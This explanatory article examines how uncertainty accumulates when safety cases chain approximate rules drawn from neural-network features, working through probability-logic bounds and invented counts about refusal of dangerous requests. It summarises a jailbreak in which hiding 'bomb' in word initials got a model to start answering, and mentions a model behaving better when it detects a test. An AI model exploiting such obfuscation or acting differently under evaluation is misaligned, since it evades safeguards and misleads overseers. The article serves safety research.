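# How much error accumulates when safety arguments chain approximate rules extracted from neural networks

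## What is an approximate rule, and how does a safety argument use one?

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a trained neural network's internal activity represents and how that activity leads to an output. Some of its findings are if-then rules, such as "when the feature for a dangerous request is active, the feature for refusal is active too". Most such rules have exceptions. Occasional exceptions do little harm when someone uses one rule at a time, but they may do more in a safety argument, where people chain several rules to reach a conclusion about the network that nobody has checked directly.

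Rule extraction is older than language models. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988. A typical rule had the form "if x1 and x5 are on and x2 is off, then the answer is class 1". In one family of methods, which reviewers call decompositional, researchers already chained rules. They extracted rules for every hidden and output unit, then merged them into rules that ran from input to output. A common test was fidelity, the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. Most of these methods suited only small, shallow networks, and researchers now use different tools to extract rules from language models.

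### Activations and features

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, computes a new list from it and passes that to the layer above. These numbers are called activations, and they depend on the network's input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a set of activations for each token.

The activations are hard to interpret one neuron (a single unit in a layer) at a time because neurons in language models typically do several seemingly unrelated jobs, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced this in very small networks, which began to share neurons among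 features once each feature was active rarely enough.

So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that some unit or direction inside the network appears to represent. The unit or direction may not actually represent that property, and Lindsey and colleagues themselves call their notion of a feature fuzzy.

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. The autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, plus a remainder. Training reduces the remainder and penalises the use of many directions at once. Each direction is a candidate feature, and its weight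 on an input is how active it is. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common.

A transcoder is similar, but it imitates what a block of neurons does to its input. Its features can therefore stand in for the neurons, and researchers can follow the connections from one feature to the next. Lindsey and colleagues built one with 30 million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The imitation is imperfect, so they include the difference between its output and the neurons' output as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

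Work from late 2026 again supports interpreting neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. If they are right, future rules may link neurons rather than the entries of a learned dictionary. This would make the rules easier to trust in some ways, but it would not change how error is calculated across a chain of rules, which depends only on how often the linked neurons or entries are active together.

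### Rules, accuracy and chains

A feature's activation is a number, but an if-then rule needs a yes or a no, so researchers must decide when a feature counts as active. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its highest value in their data. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, set a separate threshold for each feature and checked whether the feature passed it anywhere in a sentence. Two features that are never active on the same token may often be active in the same sentence, so the same pair can yield a strong rule or none, depending on whether activity is counted by token or by sentence.

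An approximate rule is a statement "if A is active, B is active" that holds for most but not all inputs where A is active. Its rule accuracy, written P(B|A), is the share of inputs with A that also have B. Its exception rate is one minus its rule accuracy. The base rate of a feature is the share of all inputs on which it is active, which can be very small. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of people of modest public profile, whom language models have learned about even though their names presumably appear far less than once per million tokens.

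Balcells and colleagues measured rule accuracy, which they call "sufficiency", for pairs of features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, over 10 million tokens of text. One of their rules runs from a feature for organisations with "Life" in their name to a next-layer feature for the term "Life", with an accuracy of at least 99.9%. The reverse rule does not follow, because a feature for terms such as "Half-Life" also leads to the "Life" feature, so an active "Life" feature does not show that the text named an organisation. P(B|A) and P(A|B) can differ greatly, so anyone who chains rules has to track the direction of each one.

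A rule's exceptions can be concentrated in one recognisable group of inputs. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, the rule is that a Canadian city followed later by the word "speaks" promotes the output "English", but a second mechanism suppresses that output for Montreal. The rule might be highly accurate on a broad sample of Canadian cities and still fail almost every time on inputs about Montreal. Friedman and colleagues found that this kind of suppression is common even in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

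Many approximate rules together form a rule graph, in which the rules connect features. A chain is a path through this graph used to infer the last feature from the first. The graph that Balcells and colleagues built has about 300,000 features and six billion possible links between neighbouring layers, too many for people to inspect one by one. Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is directly relevant to safety. Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, feed more general "harmful request" features, which feed features for refusal.

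### Exceptions and doubt

Suppose a researcher reports that a rule is 99% accurate. Two things can still be wrong, and it is easy to confuse them.

One reason a rule can be approximate is that it has exceptions. Even if the researcher has measured it correctly, B is inactive on 1% of the inputs with A. More data will not remove these exceptions, because they are a property of the network and the inputs.

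The other is doubt about the rule, meaning that the 1% figure may itself be wrong. The simplest cause is a small sample. Balcells and colleagues warn that a link may be spurious if it rests on fewer than about ten inputs where both features are active, which is common with features this rare. A rule that fails on one input in five would still show a perfect record over ten independent inputs about 11% of the time. Larger samples fix this problem, but they don't help if the sample is of the wrong kind, such as encyclopedia text for a model that will mostly answer questions from the public, or if a feature's label is wrong. Balcells and colleagues found errors in some of their automatic labels when they noticed that closely linked features had unrelated descriptions.

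A measured link between two features also may not be causal, because the features can be active together without either one causing the other. Balcells and colleagues switched features off to see what changed downstream, and found that the measured links often, but not always, matched causal ones. A reliable correlation may be enough to predict that refusal will occur, but it isn't enough to support a claim about why it occurs.

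The exception rate is how often a network breaks a rule on some population of inputs, while doubt is the assessor's uncertainty about the rule given the evidence. A rule can have a 1% exception rate that no one disputes, and a rule with no known exceptions can still deserve very little trust. Writing "99%" for both and multiplying along the chain wrongly treats them as the same quantity.

### What the chain has to show

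A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this general structure. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings consists of eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, and uses verbal grades such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A chain of extracted rules would serve as evidence for one of these claims, and how good the chain has to be depends on what that claim covers.

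An approximate rule may cover a single input. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered Austin. They traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from the Texas and "capital" features to the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California instead, the model answered Sacramento. Exception rates hardly matter for a claim like this, because anyone can check whether the Texas features were active on that prompt. The doubt is whether the network really used the traced path. The tracing gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Single-input claims are still in demand. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of AI misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

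A claim about most inputs of a kind is more ambitious. One example is the claim that a model represents nearly all requests for weapons as harmful and refuses them. Such a claim allows a few exceptions, but an exception rate is meaningful only for a specified population of inputs. The rate across all requests for weapons may differ from the rate across requests for one obscure weapon. A graph traced on a single prompt cannot establish either rate. Winnicki and colleagues keep the two kinds of evidence separate, using one graph for what occurs together across a whole textbook and another for the pathways active in a chosen passage.

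The most ambitious claim covers all inputs and is usually negative, for example that no path leads from a feature for "this is only a test" to a feature for better behaviour. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that listing every feature in a network would be a large step towards being able to say that certain kinds of circuit do not exist in it. The paper adds that statements about safety need accounts that hold both on the full range of inputs and outside it.

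Approximate rules are poorly suited to this job because a single exception can refute a claim about all inputs. A missing link in Balcells and colleagues' graph is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they set every similarity below 0.1 to zero before analysing the graph. A feature that triggered another 5% of the time would leave no link. Other connections could run through the part of the network's activity that the dictionary doesn't capture. Fewer people are now trying to close these gaps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic.

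### Why not just measure the end result?

One can test whether A leads to C by collecting inputs with A and counting how often C is active. Where this is possible, it is the better method and the chain is unnecessary. Counting isn't enough in two situations.

The inputs of concern may be too rare or too dangerous to sample. An ordinary collection of prompts may contain almost no requests for a particular toxin. Writing thousands of realistic ones takes experts and may record the knowledge that the test is meant to keep from spreading. With an AI agent that can act in the world, running the test could cause the harm being tested for. Dangerous requests in general are much easier to find. A chain is useful because it lets the researcher measure the link from "dangerous request" to "refusal" on these plentiful inputs and apply the result to the scarce ones.

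A safety claim may instead be about the network's reasons, and then the argument must also show the middle steps. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that a deep understanding of a model's insides gives a better sense of whether it works "for the right reasons", and of which changes might break it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a plain request for instructions to make a bomb. When they hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words, the model spelled it out and began to answer, then refused in the next sentence. Features for bombs were active early on, but they mostly failed to activate the features for harmful requests until the model's own text had put "make" and "bomb" together. When the researchers switched on a "make a bomb" feature sooner, the model could refuse at once. A count of refusals on plain requests would have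 looked reassuring, but it would not have located this weakness in a middle step.

### An invented example

This example uses simple, invented numbers. A researcher runs 1,000,000 prompts through a language model and records three features. A is active when the prompt asks for a particular rare, dangerous chemical. B is active when the prompt makes any kind of dangerous request. C, the feature the researcher wants to infer, is active when the model is going to refuse.

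| Active features | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 |
| B | 100,000 |
| A and B together | 990 |
| B and C together | 99,000 |

A is active on 0.1% of prompts and B on 10%. B is active on 990 of the 1,000 prompts with A, so the rule "if A then B" is 99% accurate. C is active on 99,000 of the 100,000 prompts with B, so "if B then C" is also 99% accurate. We assume that the counts are exact and the labels correct, so exceptions to the rules are the only source of error.

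The table has no row for A and C together, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses when someone asks for the rare chemical. Chaining the two rules through B could still lead a reader to conclude "if A then C", with perhaps a percent or two of exceptions.

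## How fast does uncertainty add up across the premises of a valid argument?

The guess of a percent or two comes from adding the two rules' exception rates. A theorem of probability logic lets people add uncertainties across an argument, but it applies to if-then rules only on one reading of "if". On that reading, it establishes almost nothing about a rare feature such as A.

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false, so a statement that is 99% probable has an uncertainty of 1%. If a valid argument has n premises with uncertainties u₁ to uₙ, the theorem is that

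uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

The result is usually named after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Suppes (1966) also proved it in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, and Adams and Levine (1975) remark in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that probability theorists apparently already knew it.

### Why the uncertainties add

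For each premise, we can list the prompts in a large set on which it is false. If the conclusion is false on a prompt, at least one premise must also be false there, because the argument is valid, so the prompt is on at least one of the lists. Merging the lists without duplicates therefore gives a list that contains every prompt on which the conclusion is false. The merged list is at most as long as the separate lists combined, and it is shorter if any prompt appears on more than one of them. Dividing by the number of prompts in the set gives the theorem.

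Mathematicians call the merging step the union bound, which means that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound holds whether the failures of different premises are independent, share a cause or exclude one another.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the case of two premises with a matchbox of length 1 that holds two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise. Their lengths total 1.7, so the matches must overlap by at least 0.7, and they can overlap by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter one. If the lengths represent the probabilities of the premises, the overlap represents the probability that both are true. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For n premises, the probability that all are true is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative,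 and at most the probability of the least probable premise. If the premises are independent, the probability that all are true is the product of their probabilities, which lies between the two limits.

The lower limit also applies to any conclusion that follows from the premises, but the upper limit does not, because a conclusion can be true for reasons unrelated to the argument.

The bound is guaranteed only if the argument is valid. Suppose Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. Then, as Edgington points out, Mary is at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary is 90% likely to beat John at tennis and John is 80% likely to beat Sue, nothing follows about how likely Mary is to beat Sue, because Mary could beat John and John could beat Sue without Mary beating Sue. Whether a chain of extracted rules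 is valid, like the argument about the test, depends on what "if" means in the rules.

The premises' probabilities must also come from a single probability measure, as Suppes assumes. That measure can be the share of prompts on which a statement is true, or one assessor's degrees of belief, as with doubts about the claims in a safety case. If one rule's uncertainty is measured on encyclopedia text and the next rule's on chat logs, their sum does not bound the uncertainty of the conclusion.

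### Sum against product

Suppose every premise is 99% probable and the conclusion depends on all of them. The table gives the probability that they are all true, under three assumptions about their failures.

| Premises | Failures never coincide (sum) | Failures are independent (product) | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
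| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |

Without further information, the "sum" column gives the best possible guarantee. Suppes proved this by constructing a sequence of events, each with the same small chance of failing, in which one failure makes all the later events certain. For example, with 1,000 prompts, the first premise could fail on the first ten, the second on the next ten, and so on. Ten premises would all be true on 900 prompts, but 100 premises would never all be true on the same prompt, even though each is true on 99% of prompts. Adams and Levine conclude that if each premise has uncertainty ε and the argument needs all of them, nothing is guaranteed about the conclusion once there are around 1/ε premises.

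For short arguments, adding the premises' uncertainties gives nearly the same result as multiplying their probabilities, which assumes independence. The gap is roughly ε² times n(n − 1)/2, which is less than half a percentage point for ten premises with 1% uncertainty each. With 50 such premises, assuming independence lowers the total uncertainty by about ten percentage points, so anyone who relies on that assumption has to defend it. The assumption is less useful for setting targets. To guarantee a conclusion at 95% from 50 premises, each premise must be 99.9% probable by the sum, and assuming independence lowers that only to about 99.897%.

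Real failures may overlap, and then the loss is smaller than the sum. Suppose ten rules about unrelated features each fail on 100 out of 10,000 prompts. All ten fail on the same 50 prompts, which are in a language the network barely learned, and each rule also fails on 50 prompts where the other nine hold. The sum is 1,000 failures, but it counts each shared prompt ten times. Only 550 different prompts break any rule, so all ten rules hold on 94.5% of prompts, which is higher than the roughly 90.4% we get by multiplying their individual success rates.

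Adams and Levine note that the worst case requires extreme dependence, in which the failure of one premise excludes the failure of any other. People who offer several premises normally mean them as separately acquired pieces of information. Strange inputs probably break several of a network's rules at once, so some overlap is a reasonable guess, but a researcher who knows where each rule fails can merge the lists of failures and count instead of guessing. Overlap also has a drawback, since it concentrates the failures on one kind of prompt.

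Measured probabilities also come with margins of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) describes how Hailperin and Nilsson used linear programming to find the tightest limits on a conclusion's probability when each premise's probability is known only to within a range. These calculations quickly become infeasible for large problems. The simple sum is still easy to compute by adding the highest plausible uncertainty for each premise.

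### Premises the conclusion can do without

Adding up the uncertainties of all the premises gives a needlessly high bound if the conclusion does not need every premise. The same encyclopedia entry has an example with four premises, p, q, r and s, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The conclusion is "p, and also q or r". The sum is 9/11, which is close to useless as a bound. Leaving out s, which the argument does not use, reduces it to 5/11. That is still too high, because the conclusion needs only one of q and r.

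Adams and Levine found a general way to account for this. They call a set of premises essential if the conclusion no longer follows once the whole set is gone. Consider only the essential sets with no members to spare, meaning that putting any one premise back would restore the argument. The weight of a premise is one divided by the size of the smallest such set to which it belongs, or zero if it belongs to none. The uncertainty of the conclusion is then at most

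w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. In the example, p is essential on its own and has weight 1. Together q and r form an essential pair, so each has weight 1/2, and s has weight 0. The bound comes to 1/11 + 1/11 + 1/11, or 3/11.

Adding r as a backup does not improve the guarantee here. The argument from p and q alone has the same bound of 3/11, because in the worst case q and r fail on the same prompts. If one of them is less uncertain than the other, the guarantee depends on the less uncertain one, and dropping the other does not change it.

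Redundancy helps more when a conclusion needs only some of its premises. Suppose it needs any two out of three, each with uncertainty ε. The conclusion can fail on a prompt only if at least two premises fail on that prompt. The three premises' failures total 3ε, and each failure of the conclusion accounts for at least two of them, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 1.5ε. Relying on a fixed pair would give a bound of 2ε. When ε is 10%, the two-out-of-three bound is 15%, but if the failures are independent, the actual uncertainty is 2.8%.

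The same counting works for large sets. If the conclusion is that more than a of n premises are true, its uncertainty is at most ε/(1 − a/n). Adams and Levine apply this to a telephone survey that lists 1,000 people as Democrats, where each entry has a 2% chance of being wrong. These uncertainties add up to 20, far above 1, so the sum guarantees nothing about the claim that all 1,000 are Democrats. The claim that more than 900 are Democrats fails only if at least 100 entries are wrong, so its uncertainty is at most 20%. Even this bound is very cautious, because if the errors were independent, we would expect about 20 of them, and 100 would practically never occur.

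Much of the confidence in such a conclusion may therefore come from an unstated assumption of independence. Adams and Levine call some arguments "deceptively deductive" for this reason. Suppose there are ten names and a statement for every pair, 45 in all, that the two names belong to the same individual. If each statement has an uncertainty of 10%, the conclusion that all ten names belong to one individual can have an uncertainty of 50%. But in a simple model where the statements are reports with independent errors, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 2%, even if each report is only two-thirds reliable. The argument is valid either way, but the independence of the errors makes it convincing, and whether they are independent is an empirical question.

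The uncertainty of a conclusion reached through a single chain of rules can be as large as the sum of the rules' uncertainties. Adams and Levine discuss inferring the order of n things from comparisons of every pair. Only the n − 1 comparisons between neighbours are essential. The others have weight zero, however many there are, and the uncertainty of the conclusion can reach (n − 1)ε. Every rule on a path through a rule graph likewise has weight 1, because the last feature no longer follows from the first if any rule on the path is missing.

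The size of the graph, however, does not matter. A conclusion drawn along ten links rests on ten premises, even if the graph has billions of possible links. A mistake elsewhere in the graph does not affect that conclusion.

### What the material reading hides

The theorem requires premises that are either true or false on each prompt. "A is active" meets this requirement, but "if A is active, B is active" has no obvious truth value on a prompt where A is inactive. Logic textbooks use the material conditional, which means "not A, or B". It is false only where A is active and B is not, so it is true wherever A is inactive. With this reading, a chain of rules is a valid argument and the theorem applies. Rule accuracy, however, is a conditional probability, and Adams and Levine explicitly exclude conditionals whose probability is defined that way.

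In the invented example of a million prompts, the rule from the rare chemical (A) to dangerous requests (B) and the rule from dangerous requests to refusal (C) were each 99% accurate. They appear even more accurate when read as material conditionals.

| Rule, read as a material conditional | Prompts on which it is false | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| If A then B | 10 | 99.999% |
| If B then C | 1,000 | 99.9% |
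| If A then C | at most 1,010 | at least 99.899% |

The two premises here can never fail together, because the first fails only where B is inactive and the second only where B is active. Such mutually exclusive failures are unusual among premises in general but guaranteed for neighbouring rules in a chain, so the product rule is the wrong rule for them.

A probability of 99.899% for "if A then C" does not show that C is usually active when A is, because A is active on only 1,000 prompts and C could be inactive on all of them. There are 1,000 prompts with B but without C, and these could include all 990 prompts on which A and B are both active. The remaining ten prompts with A have no B, and the model might not refuse those either. In that case, all the original counts would be correct and "if A then C" would still be 99.9% probable, but the model would never refuse a request for the chemical.

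The chain adds nothing here, because "if A then C" can be false only when A occurs, and A occurs on just 1,000 prompts. That limits the failures to 1,000 whatever the rules are, which is slightly better than the theorem's limit of 1,010. By the same reasoning, "if A then the model complies" and "if A then the prompt is in Latin" are each at least 99.9% probable. The theorem would be of some use if A were common. If A occurred on 50,000 prompts and the two rules failed as often as before, "if A then C" would fail on at most 1,010 of them, or about 2%.

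This is a general defect of the material reading, which makes every conditional with an unlikely first part likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conditionals* gives the example of someone who thinks that the Republicans will lose an election, and also rejects the claim that they will double income tax if they win. It is sensible to hold both opinions, but on the material reading they are grossly inconsistent.

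Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, explains the problem in terms of bets. A bet on "if A then C" is called off whenever A does not occur. Such a bet can be very unlikely to lose just because it is nearly always off, and only losses matter on the material reading. Adams suggests instead that a bet on a conditional is justified when it is much more likely to be won than lost. In the bad case above, someone who bet on "if A then C" for each of the million prompts would have 999,000 bets called off, lose 1,000 and win none.

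The difference between the two readings is easy to miss because they nearly agree about features that are almost always active. Suppes considers a single step from "B is active" and "if B then C" to "C is active", where both premises have a probability of at least 99%. The conclusion then has a probability of at least 98% under the material reading, and at least 98.01% if "if B then C" is read as a conditional probability.

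Applying the theorem to one prompt at a time does not avoid the problem. The argument would be that A is active on this prompt, that B is active if A is, that C is active if B is, and therefore that C is active. This argument is valid, and Adams shows that ordinary truth-functional logic is safe when the conclusion, as here, is not itself a conditional. But once we know that A is active, the premises need their probabilities among the 1,000 prompts with A. "If A then B" is 99% probable there. In the bad case, "If B then C" is true on only the ten of those prompts without B, so its probability is 1% rather than 99.9%. The uncertainties add up to 100%, so the theorem rightly gives no guarantee that C is active.

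Adams describes this as the usual pattern. When highly probable premises lead to an improbable conditional, anyone who learned that the conditional's first part was true would have to withdraw one of the premises. Here they would withdraw "if B then C". That rule's 99.9% figure came from a million prompts of every kind, and nobody had checked the rule on requests for this chemical.

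## Why can two nearly exceptionless rules lead to a false conclusion?

On the material reading, a chain of rules is valid, but its conclusion carries almost no information when the first feature is rare. An alternative is to read "if A then B" as a high-probability conditional, meaning that P(B|A) is high. Such a rule concerns only prompts with A, and P(B|A) is the rule accuracy that researchers measure. However, chaining is not valid on this reading. Two rules can each be arbitrarily close to 100% accurate and still lead from A to a feature that is never active when A is.

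### Two counterexamples

Adams illustrates the problem with an election between Brown and Smith. If Brown wins, Smith will very probably retire to private life, as he has hinted. If Smith dies before the election, Brown will almost certainly win. Chaining these conditionals gives "if Smith dies before the election, Smith will retire to private life", which is absurd.

Both premises are reasonable. "If Brown wins, Smith will retire" fails if Smith dies first, but this is so unlikely that it barely lowers the conditional's probability. The conclusion, however, applies only to the case where Smith dies first.

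In another of Adams's examples, the same exception leads to a false conclusion from a single rule. Someone starts with "if Brown wins, Smith will retire" and infers "if Smith dies before the election and Brown wins, Smith will retire". Logicians call this step strengthening the antecedent, because it adds a condition to the "if" part of the rule and so narrows the set of cases. Every chain contains a hidden step of this kind. A researcher who goes from A to B and then to C needs "if B then C" to hold on the prompts with both A and B, but has measured it on all prompts with B.

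Roche, in *A condition for transitivity in high probability*, locates the gap by splitting P(C|A) into two parts:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|A and not B).

When "if A then B" is very accurate, P(not B|A) is tiny, so P(C|A) depends almost entirely on P(C|A and B). The accuracy of "if B then C" does not determine that probability, because the prompts with A may be a small and unusual part of the prompts with B.

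A rule with no exceptions still holds when a condition is added. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2024) uses the example "if Alice goes to the party, Bob will". If Alice going guarantees that Bob will go, he will also go when Alice and Carol both do. But if Alice going only makes it likely that Bob will, he may well stay at home when Carol goes too.

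People often chain conditionals but rarely reach conclusions as silly as Smith's retirement. Adams argues that this is because speakers follow norms that go beyond having good evidence. For example, someone who is sure that a game will take place in any weather should say "the game will be played, even if it rains". Saying "if it rains, the game will be played" would be misleading, because a listener might infer that if there is no game, it hasn't rained. Similarly, Adams argues, someone who had Smith's possible death in mind would not say without qualification that Smith will retire if Brown wins. A program that lists every pair of features above some level of accuracy does not apply these norms, so a rule graph lacks a safeguard that people rely on in conversation.

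### A test of validity for conditionals

Adams proposes a test of validity for uncertain conditionals. An inference passes if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever every premise has a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here, the probability of "if A then C" is the conditional probability of C given A. If chaining passed this test, researchers could meet any accuracy short of 100% that a regulator demanded for "if A then C" by finding accurate enough rules.

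Chaining two rules can lead to a false conclusion even when both are almost always right. Suppose "if B then C" fails on a small fraction δ of the prompts where B is active, and A is active on exactly those prompts. "If A then B" then has no exceptions, but C is never active when A is. Making δ smaller makes A rarer, but P(C|A) stays at zero for any δ above zero.

A stricter standard of accuracy therefore cannot make chaining safe by itself. Chaining also remains unsafe if we keep only rules whose first feature raises the probability of the second. Roche describes a construction by the philosopher Igor Douven in which both rules meet this condition and have accuracies arbitrarily close to 1, while P(C|A) is arbitrarily close to 0. In the invented example of a million prompts, B is active on 99% of prompts with A and only 10% of prompts overall, so A is strong evidence for B, yet the model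 may still refuse none of the prompts with A.

Adams also gave a test for inferences that uses bets on a single case. An inference passes if some selection of its premises meets two conditions. First, whenever no bet on those premises loses, the bet on the conclusion doesn't lose. Second, whenever at least one of those bets wins and none loses, the bet on the conclusion wins. Chaining violates the second condition. On a prompt with B and C but without A, the bet on "if B then C" wins, while the bets on "if A then B" and "if A then C" are both called off.

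In the running example, at most 990 of the 99,000 prompts with B and C can also have A, so at least 98,010 lack A. Nearly all the evidence for "if B then C" therefore comes from prompts that don't test "if A then C".

A valid substitute for chaining infers "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if A and B then C". It is one of eight rules from which Adams can derive every inference that passes the test, at least from a finite set of premises. But using it requires finding out how often C is active on prompts with A, which the researcher hoped to avoid. Adams reports that adding unrestricted chaining to the eight rules would let them yield every inference that is valid on the material reading. That would bring back absurdities such as "if this prompt is about the rare chemical, it is in Latin".

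### How low can the accuracy of the conclusion be?

Chaining is safe in some cases and useless in others, and the difference depends on one more number. Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, worked out exactly what two rules imply about P(C|A) when that number is available. They write

- x for P(C|B), the accuracy of "if B then C"
- y for P(B|A), the accuracy of "if A then B"
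- t for P(A|A or B), the share of prompts with A among those that have A, B or both.

If t is greater than zero, the lowest possible value of P(C|A) is

max{0, xy − (1 − t)(1 − x)/t}.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of base rates. (1 − t)/t is the number of prompts with B but not A, divided by the number with A. This equals P(B)/P(A) − y. Substituting it and collecting terms gives

P(C|A) ≥ y − (1 − x) × P(B)/P(A),

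or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The exception rate of "if A then B" counts once, while that of "if B then C" is multiplied by the base-rate ratio P(B)/P(A).

An exception rate of 1% for "if B then C" means that C is inactive on 1% of the prompts where B is active. If B is active on 100 times as many prompts as A, these exceptions are as numerous as the prompts where A is active, so they could include every prompt where A and B are both active.

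In the running example, B is active on 100,000 prompts and both rules are 99% accurate. In the table, these numbers stay fixed while A becomes more common.

| Prompts with A | Prompts with A and B | Base-rate ratio | Lowest possible accuracy of "if A then C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 49,500 | 2 | 0.97 |

Counting confirms each result. In every case, 1,000 prompts have B but not C. If A is active on 1,000 prompts, these exceptions can include all 990 prompts with A and B, which is the bad case where the model never refuses a request for the chemical. If A is active on 10,000 prompts, the exceptions can include at most 1,000 of the 9,900 with A and B, so C must be active on at least 8,900, or 89% of the prompts with A. If A is active on 50,000 prompts, C must be active on at least 48,500 of the 49,500 with A and B, or 97% of the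 prompts with A.

In the original example, the model could also refuse every request for the rare chemical, because the 99,000 prompts with B and C may include all 990 with A and B, and C may be active on the other ten prompts with A. The counts are consistent with any exception rate from 0 to 100 percent, including the natural guess of one or two percent.

More accurate rules would help, but the required accuracy depends on how rare A is. To guarantee a refusal rate of 95% on the 1,000 prompts with A, we could allow at most 40 exceptions to "if B then C" among the 100,000 prompts with B, which is an accuracy of 99.96%. If A were active on 25,000 prompts, the original 99% would be enough.

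When A and B are equally common, the ratio is 1 and the bound comes from adding the exception rates. Roche gives the example of a card drawn from a shuffled deck. Let A be "the card is from two to six", B "from four to eight" and C "from six to ten". Three of the five values in A are also in B, and three of the five in B are also in C, so each rule is 60% accurate. The two 40% exception rates add up to 80%, so P(C|A) should be at least 20%. It is exactly 20%, since six is the only value in both A and C.

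Without information about t, the two rules imply nothing about P(C|A). According to Gilio and colleagues, this is true even if both rules are 100% accurate. Their theory allows conditional probabilities when the condition has probability zero, and P(C|A) can then be anything from 0 to 1.

Safety testing can come close to this case. Suppose the model refuses every dangerous request in a test set, but the set contains no requests for the rare chemical. "If A then B" may be exceptionless by definition, since any request for this chemical is dangerous. The refusals still do not show what the model would do if someone asked for it. In *Probability Semantics for Aristotelian Syllogisms*, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2020) find the same gap in the well-known syllogism "every M is P, every S is M, therefore every S is P". On their probabilistic reading, it needs the extra premise that P(S|S or M) is above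 zero.

With that premise, exceptionless rules do chain. If x and y are both 1, the bound is 1 however rare A is, because there are no exceptions for the base-rate ratio to multiply. But once "if B then C" has any exceptions, a rare enough A can fall entirely within them.

### Longer chains

The same reasoning extends to a chain of any length. Call the features A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, and let εᵢ be the exception rate of the rule from Aᵢ₋₁ to Aᵢ. Suppose A₀ is active on a prompt but Aₙ is not. Then the chain has a first inactive feature. The feature just before it is active, so the prompt is an exception to the rule between them. Every prompt on which the chain fails is therefore an exception to at least one of its rules.

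The number of failures can't be larger than the number of exceptions to all the rules together. The rule from Aᵢ₋₁ to Aᵢ has exceptions on a share εᵢ × P(Aᵢ₋₁) of all prompts. Adding these shares and dividing by P(A₀) gives

P(not Aₙ|A₀) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ × P(A₁)/P(A₀) + … + εₙ × P(Aₙ₋₁)/P(A₀).

With two rules, this is the bound from the theorem above. It is also closely related to the sum of uncertainties on the material reading. That sum limits the fraction of all prompts that have A₀ without Aₙ, and dividing it by P(A₀) limits the fraction of prompts with A₀ that lack Aₙ. In the running example, the material reading allowed 1,010 failures in a million prompts. Only 1,000 of those prompts have A, so the bound allows every one of them to fail.

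The bound is reached if every exception to every rule occurs on a prompt with A₀ and no two exceptions occur on the same prompt. The table compares chains of four rules, each 99% accurate.

| Prompts with A₀ | With A₁ | With A₂ | With A₃ | Guaranteed accuracy of "if A₀ then A₄" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 85% |
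| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |

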